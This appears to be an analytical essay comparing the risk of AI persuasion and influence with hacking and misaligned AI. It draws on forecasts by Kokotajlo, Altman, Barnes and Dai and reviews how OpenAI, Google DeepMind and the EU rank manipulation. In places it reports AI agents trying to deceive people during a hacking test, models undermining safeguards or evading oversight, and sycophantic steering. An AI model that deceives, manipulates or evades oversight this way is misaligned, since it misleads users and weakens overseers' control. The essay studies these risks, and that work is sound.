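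Which problem a team should work on next depends on how much of each risk it could remove, as well as how large each risk is. In a hypothetical case, rogue AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and AI persuasion has a 1% chance. The team could remove either a thousandth of the larger risk or a fiftieth of the smaller one. Working on rogue AI would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, while working on persuasion would lower it by 0.02 points.

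### Forecasts that persuasion would come early

In *Persuasion Tools*, written two years before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that AI would improve the means of persuasion people already had. His examples were software that analyses which messages work, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and coaching programs that advise a human persuader. None of these requires an AI that can do everything a person can. Kokotajlo expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve as well, so he thought society would get somewhat worse at reasoning together but would not go mad.

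He thought even a modest decline would matter because he defined the deadline for AI safety as the last day on which people can still reduce the risk, rather than the day an AI takes over. Suppose people need ten years of work to make AI safe, and dangerous systems will arrive in eleven. If worse public debate slows the work by 15%, it takes nearly twelve years and misses the deadline.

Kokotajlo was much more cautious about priority, giving a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem to work on than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also doubted that he and his colleagues could do much to stop the decline.

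The experiments bear out Kokotajlo's forecast that chatbots would become good persuaders, but they give less support to the forecast that collective reasoning would get worse. Eight weeks of hidden argument barely changed people's political views, and chatbots that keep to accurate claims can talk people out of conspiracy theories. If AI improves public debate on balance, it gives people more time instead of less. However, Kokotajlo worried most about people who would use the tools on themselves to strengthen their belief in an ideology they already held. A sycophantic assistant could have that effect, but finding out would take years of observation.

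In the best-known forecast, Sam Altman predicted on 25 October 2023 that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces his post. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said that the events of 2025 had proved him right.

That verdict was premature. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters and professional fundraisers, published in June 2026, covered only short typed conversations, so they show that AI is superhuman at one kind of persuasion. It is hard to judge whether this happened "well before" superhuman general intelligence, because there is no agreed test for that.

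Altman later said in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, that most people who think about AI safety fear either bad people using AI or an AI that takes over on purpose. He finds it scarier that models could take over by accident. If the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, then "it just subtly convinces you of something" without any intention. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

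Cowen's experience is good evidence about lectures, but students don't usually ask their professor for advice about investments or family emails, as people do with AI models. Altman's scenario also doesn't require a model to persuade anyone of much in a single conversation, but it does require the model to influence most users in the same direction. That is the part of premise 5 with the least evidence.

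### Barnes's estimates and her second thoughts

Beth Barnes addressed timing most precisely in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She estimated the chance that three kinds of persuasive AI would become technically possible at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. She assumed someone would spend about $100 million on the attempt. The table gives her estimates and the most relevant evidence since then.

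| Kind of AI | What it would do to about half of the people who used it | Barnes's estimate | Closest evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Win more trust than any other source for days, even after a warning that it may lie | 15% | None |
| Companion | Form a bond within months, and sway opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% | Growing attachment in four-week trials |
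| Assistant | Become their preferred adviser on questions they can't check, and filter their information | 30% | Analysts' choices matched an agent's leans 86% of the time |

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". Her main reason for expecting a gap was that persuasion is easier to learn than strategy. A developer can score a ten-minute chat by asking people afterwards what they think, but has to wait months or years to learn whether a business plan worked. Her main reason for doubt was that evolution should have removed most simple weaknesses, because people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly in the distant past.

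The assistant has come closest to matching Barnes's description. However, the analysts spent about an hour on one task, and nobody has shown that half of all users trust an assistant more than their friends. One of Barnes's examples of strategic AI was a system that could do 90% of a chief executive's job. When Cowen asked in October 2025 how long it would be before AI ran 85% of one of OpenAI's divisions, Altman answered "some small single-digit number of years". If his guess is right, persuasive assistants will probably have arrived more than a year before strategic AI, which Barnes thought was possible but unlikely.

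Yet Barnes says in her preface that she paid too much attention to this question. She came to think the bigger risk might arise after researchers solved alignment in a narrow sense. Every AI might then do what its user wanted, while people still lacked the philosophical competence to stop persuasive systems from distorting how they think about their values.

She also rated persuasion, as a problem separate from alignment, about a tenth as large as the standard scenarios of alignment failure. She thought it might be just as reasonable to divide the problems differently, so that society-wide persuasion would play a significant part in a quarter of those scenarios and deception would play some part in almost all of them. This is a good reason not to treat influence and misaligned AI as separate problems, one of which must come first. An AI that seized power would probably have to deceive people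 to do it, and that deception is part of the influence problem.

### Whether aligned systems could corrupt human values

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, has raised a version of the worry Barnes ended up with. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to think human values are any more reliable in unfamiliar situations. An AI that sincerely tried to help could give people so much power so quickly that their moral ideas no longer applied. It could also answer a request for moral advice with an extremely persuasive but wrong argument.

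Dai adds that other people's AI systems might deliberately try to change someone's values, and thinks attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values, so it is easy to train an AI to manipulate. A defender has to teach an AI to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. The philosophers' disagreements over nagging and guilt trips, described earlier, suggest that Dai is right about this last point.

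One reply is that people don't have to trust their first reaction, because they can reason step by step and notice when an argument has led them to a strange conclusion. Dai grants that this often protects people from each other but doubts that it would work against much stronger pressure, and points to cults and Nazism as cases where it failed.

The experiments on conspiracy theories count against Dai's view of attack and defence, at least for factual questions, because a second chatbot's rebuttal more than undid the effect of the first one's falsehoods. But that defence works by checking claims against the facts, and a second chatbot would have no fact to check if the first argued that people have no duties to their elderly parents.

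If Dai is right, it would be a mistake to stop after solving alignment, because perfectly obedient systems could still do the damage. His worry therefore doesn't support premise 6 as stated. It implies that part of the influence problem comes last, after the alignment problem that most researchers are trying to solve.

### The case for hacking and misaligned agents

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's safety rules. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an alert threshold for hacking,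 according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. Google sets these thresholds below its critical level to give an early warning.

Neither company has made a comparable announcement about manipulation. This gives only limited support to the view that hacking is the more urgent problem, because in August 2026 OpenAI had no danger level for persuasion that a model could have reached.

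The harm from hacking is also easier to see. If an AI shuts down a hospital's computers, the staff know within minutes, and patients may die that day. A consistent bias in its financial advice might cost a country more money in total, but slowly and without an obvious culprit.

A similar argument applies to misaligned agents. Barnes argued that once AI can plan strategically at a superhuman level, people should concentrate on its attempts to gain power, because manipulation would be only one of its tools. In a small example from the AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, agents trying to solve a hacking challenge also tried to deceive people. Someone monitoring only for political persuasion would have missed these attempts, and someone monitoring only the computers might have too, since the most serious attempt depended on one person's approval.

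### A simple timeline

Three dates determine when the influence problem begins and ends. They are the date when AI systems can persuade well (P), the date when people widely rely on them (R), and the date when researchers can read their goals (G). Before P the systems can't change many minds, and before R they have few minds to change. The exposed period therefore runs from the later of P and R until G:

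exposed period = G − (the later of P and R)

If P were 2026, R 2028 and G 2033, people would be exposed for five years, from 2028 to 2033. If researchers learned to read goals by 2027 instead, there would be no exposed period.

The record to December 2026 doesn't give a single value for any of the dates, because each depends on how much one demands.

| Date | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
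| P: systems persuade well | 2024, when chatbots shifted voters' preferences in an experiment | Not yet, because hidden persuasion in everyday use has had little effect |
| R: people widely rely on them | October 2025, when by Altman's count a tenth of the world used ChatGPT each week | Not yet, if it means leaving important decisions to AI |
| G: researchers can read their goals | 2027, Dario Amodei's target for detecting most problems | Perhaps never reliably, as Neel Nanda suspects |

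On the lenient readings, the exposed period began in October 2025 and has lasted 14 months. If interpretability met Amodei's target at the end of 2027, the whole period would last a little over two years. If persuading well means beating human experts, the period began in early 2026 instead. On the strict readings, the period hasn't started, but once it starts it may never end.

The dispute over P is the most important, and it depends on whether taking an adviser's side on a decision counts as being persuaded. The strict reading, which excludes advice, relies on Kalla's experiment, which tested hidden political argument. If advice counts, the trial with the analysts shows that AI could persuade well by the autumn of 2026 at the latest. The reading that includes advice seems better, because premise 6 is about people who consult AI about their work, as the analysts did.

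On the lenient readings, exposure to AI influence began ten months before OpenAI's warning about Astra, but on the strict readings, hacking came first. Either way, persuasive assistants, agents that deceive strangers and models with possibly critical hacking abilities all appeared within about a year of each other, so people didn't have years to deal with influence before the other problems arrived.

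The model leaves out a lot. During an exposed period, harm could happen without anyone seeing the cause, but only if the systems' biases are bad and push in the same direction. Reading one AI system's goals doesn't end the exposure permanently, since the next system may have different goals or hide them better.

Most importantly, G matters only for the AI's own goals. If a company has told its assistant to favour a sponsor, or a government has built its version of history into a chatbot, inspecting the network may show only that the AI is following instructions. That kind of exposure ends when someone discloses or bans the instruction, which could happen long before or after G.

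### Whether influence has to be solved before the rest

Researchers increasingly use AI systems in AI safety work. Suppose an engineer has to choose between two reasonable tests of whether a new model is safe, and asks an assistant which to use. If she behaves like the analysts, she will probably choose the test the assistant favours and later give its reasons as her own. If thousands of engineers and officials do the same, an unexplained bias in one popular assistant could affect how the whole field checks its work.

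This is the strongest argument for putting influence first in the order of dependence, but it is not enough to establish premise 6. Both of the engineer's tests were reasonable, so if the assistant favoured one by accident, that need not do much harm. It would be dangerous if the assistant tended to favour tests that systems like itself can pass, but there is no evidence of that. A more likely but milder problem is that the field would lose variety if everyone ran the same test.

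Conversely, Barnes thought it "highly likely" that protecting people from manipulative systems would require progress in alignment. If so, a society that put off alignment research until it had trustworthy advisers would never get them, because only that research could produce them.

People can escape this circle because neither problem completely prevents progress on the other. The engineer could consult assistants from two developers, ask each for the best case against its own recommendation, and get a colleague to choose a test without AI help. These precautions don't solve the influence problem, but they let other work continue in the meantime. So the influence problem may well make other problems harder to solve, as premise 6 says, without needing to be solved first.

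### How OpenAI ranks the risk

OpenAI once listed persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk to track, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and models acting autonomously. The list appeared in an early version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling such risks. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the list. OpenAI said that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria for a framework that deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

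OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other ways the company would deal with persuasion, including its written rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI didn't explain which of its five criteria persuasion fails. The table is an attempt to apply them.

| Criterion | Does AI persuasion meet it? |
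|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm | Perhaps, for example through a few officials who control weapons |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for harm | Partly, since trials measure changes of mind but not what follows from them |
| Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's threshold | Only in extreme scenarios so far |
| Net new: nobody could do it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably, since one model can hold millions of conversations at once |
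| Instantaneous or irremediable | Doubtful for slow changes of opinion, which people can often reverse |

By these criteria, OpenAI's decision was defensible for political persuasion, and Kalla's results have made it look better. But the criteria are badly suited to slow, widespread influence, which a threshold based on sudden or irreversible harm would miss. Six months after the decision, Altman described roughly this danger when he told Cowen that he thought a lot about models subtly convincing the whole world of something.

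Outsiders disagreed about what the change meant. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a research category, OpenAI's term for a danger it studies but doesn't yet track. He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best things about the earlier version.

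Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, but two of its research categories still cover some of the same content. One covers models that can carry out long operations without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". The other covers models that undermine their own safeguards, including by deception. OpenAI therefore still studied persuasion as a step towards some other disaster, much as Barnes recommended for the period after strategic AI arrives, but no longer treated it as a severe danger in its own right.

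Manipulation returned to OpenAI's official list of risks 13 months later, mainly because of legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) announced a second set of rules on 28 May to meet those requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control. It defines three tiers of ability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory".

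OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, particularly against influence operations. This makes sense for a propaganda campaign, whose success depends on how many people it reaches. It is much less convincing for unplanned bias in the model itself, which a company won't find by looking for coordinated campaigns. Developers can look for that kind of bias before release by changing one detail of a question and comparing the answers.

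### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A critical capability level is the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company said the level built on its earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that it would keep working to understand and measure the risk.

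The company has made some use of the threshold. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four main areas of risk, and the trials with 10,101 people followed in March 2026. But Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" when it published those trials.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the latest that Google DeepMind listed in July 2026, keeps the threshold. It also adds lower warning levels, intended to catch less extreme risks sooner. These cover weapons and risks from misalignment and automated AI research, but not manipulation. The omission is odd because the evidence so far points much more to small effects on many people than to large effects in a crisis.

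Google also classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as hostile actors using a model to cause harm. This definition doesn't cover an assistant that steers people because of an accident of training or because its developer chose to favour its own products. Google assesses misalignment separately, but mainly to find models that could evade oversight or speed up AI research. So although OpenAI and Google disagree about whether to have a threshold for manipulation, both assume it is mainly something outsiders do with a model.

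### The European rules

The European Union focuses less on outsiders. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause bans exploiting people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Act's stated reason is that such techniques undermine people's autonomy and free choice.

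Article 5 would probably apply to an adviser that secretly steered people into ruinous investments. It is unlikely to apply to a hidden payment for recommending a decent vacuum cleaner, since the buyer suffers little harm. It also wouldn't apply to the analysts' agent, which gave honest reasons for a reasonable choice. The requirement of significant harm keeps the ban from covering much ordinary advertising, but it also excludes influence that has a large total effect while affecting each person only slightly.

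The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing that problem. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models, and signatories have to assess harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, the same four as in OpenAI's governance framework. The code covers manipulation of large populations and of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it applies both to a faint bias across millions of conversations and to a minister who trusts an AI assistant. Signing is voluntary, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying rules.

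The code gives manipulation the same formal rank as weapons and hacking. If rank is meant to reflect the likely number of deaths, the evidence doesn't yet justify this. The ranking is easier to justify as a way to make companies collect evidence. So far, the code has led OpenAI to list the risk, but not to set a level at which it would act.

### Where the next hour should go

Someone who can find flaws in hospital software should probably keep doing that, and nothing in the evidence about AI influence suggests they should retrain as a psychologist. The danger from these flaws is immediate, the work has a clear result, and few people have the skills.

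The choice is different for people who could work on either problem and for funders deciding what to pay for next. Some work on influence is cheap. Rerunning a standard test of whether three models would argue for harmful positions cost about $16. Checking whether an assistant favours its developer's products, or always picks the same side of an open question, needn't cost much more. Even if persuasion is only a tenth as dangerous as misaligned AI, as Barnes guessed, checks like these could be worth an afternoon's work.

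Some of the work also gets harder with delay. To measure how years of using an assistant affect people's opinions, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use one. About half of American adults already use AI chatbots, and those who don't are becoming less typical. In a few years it may be impossible to find enough ordinary people for the comparison. A flaw in a hospital's software, by contrast, will be as easy to study next year as it is today, provided nobody exploits it first.
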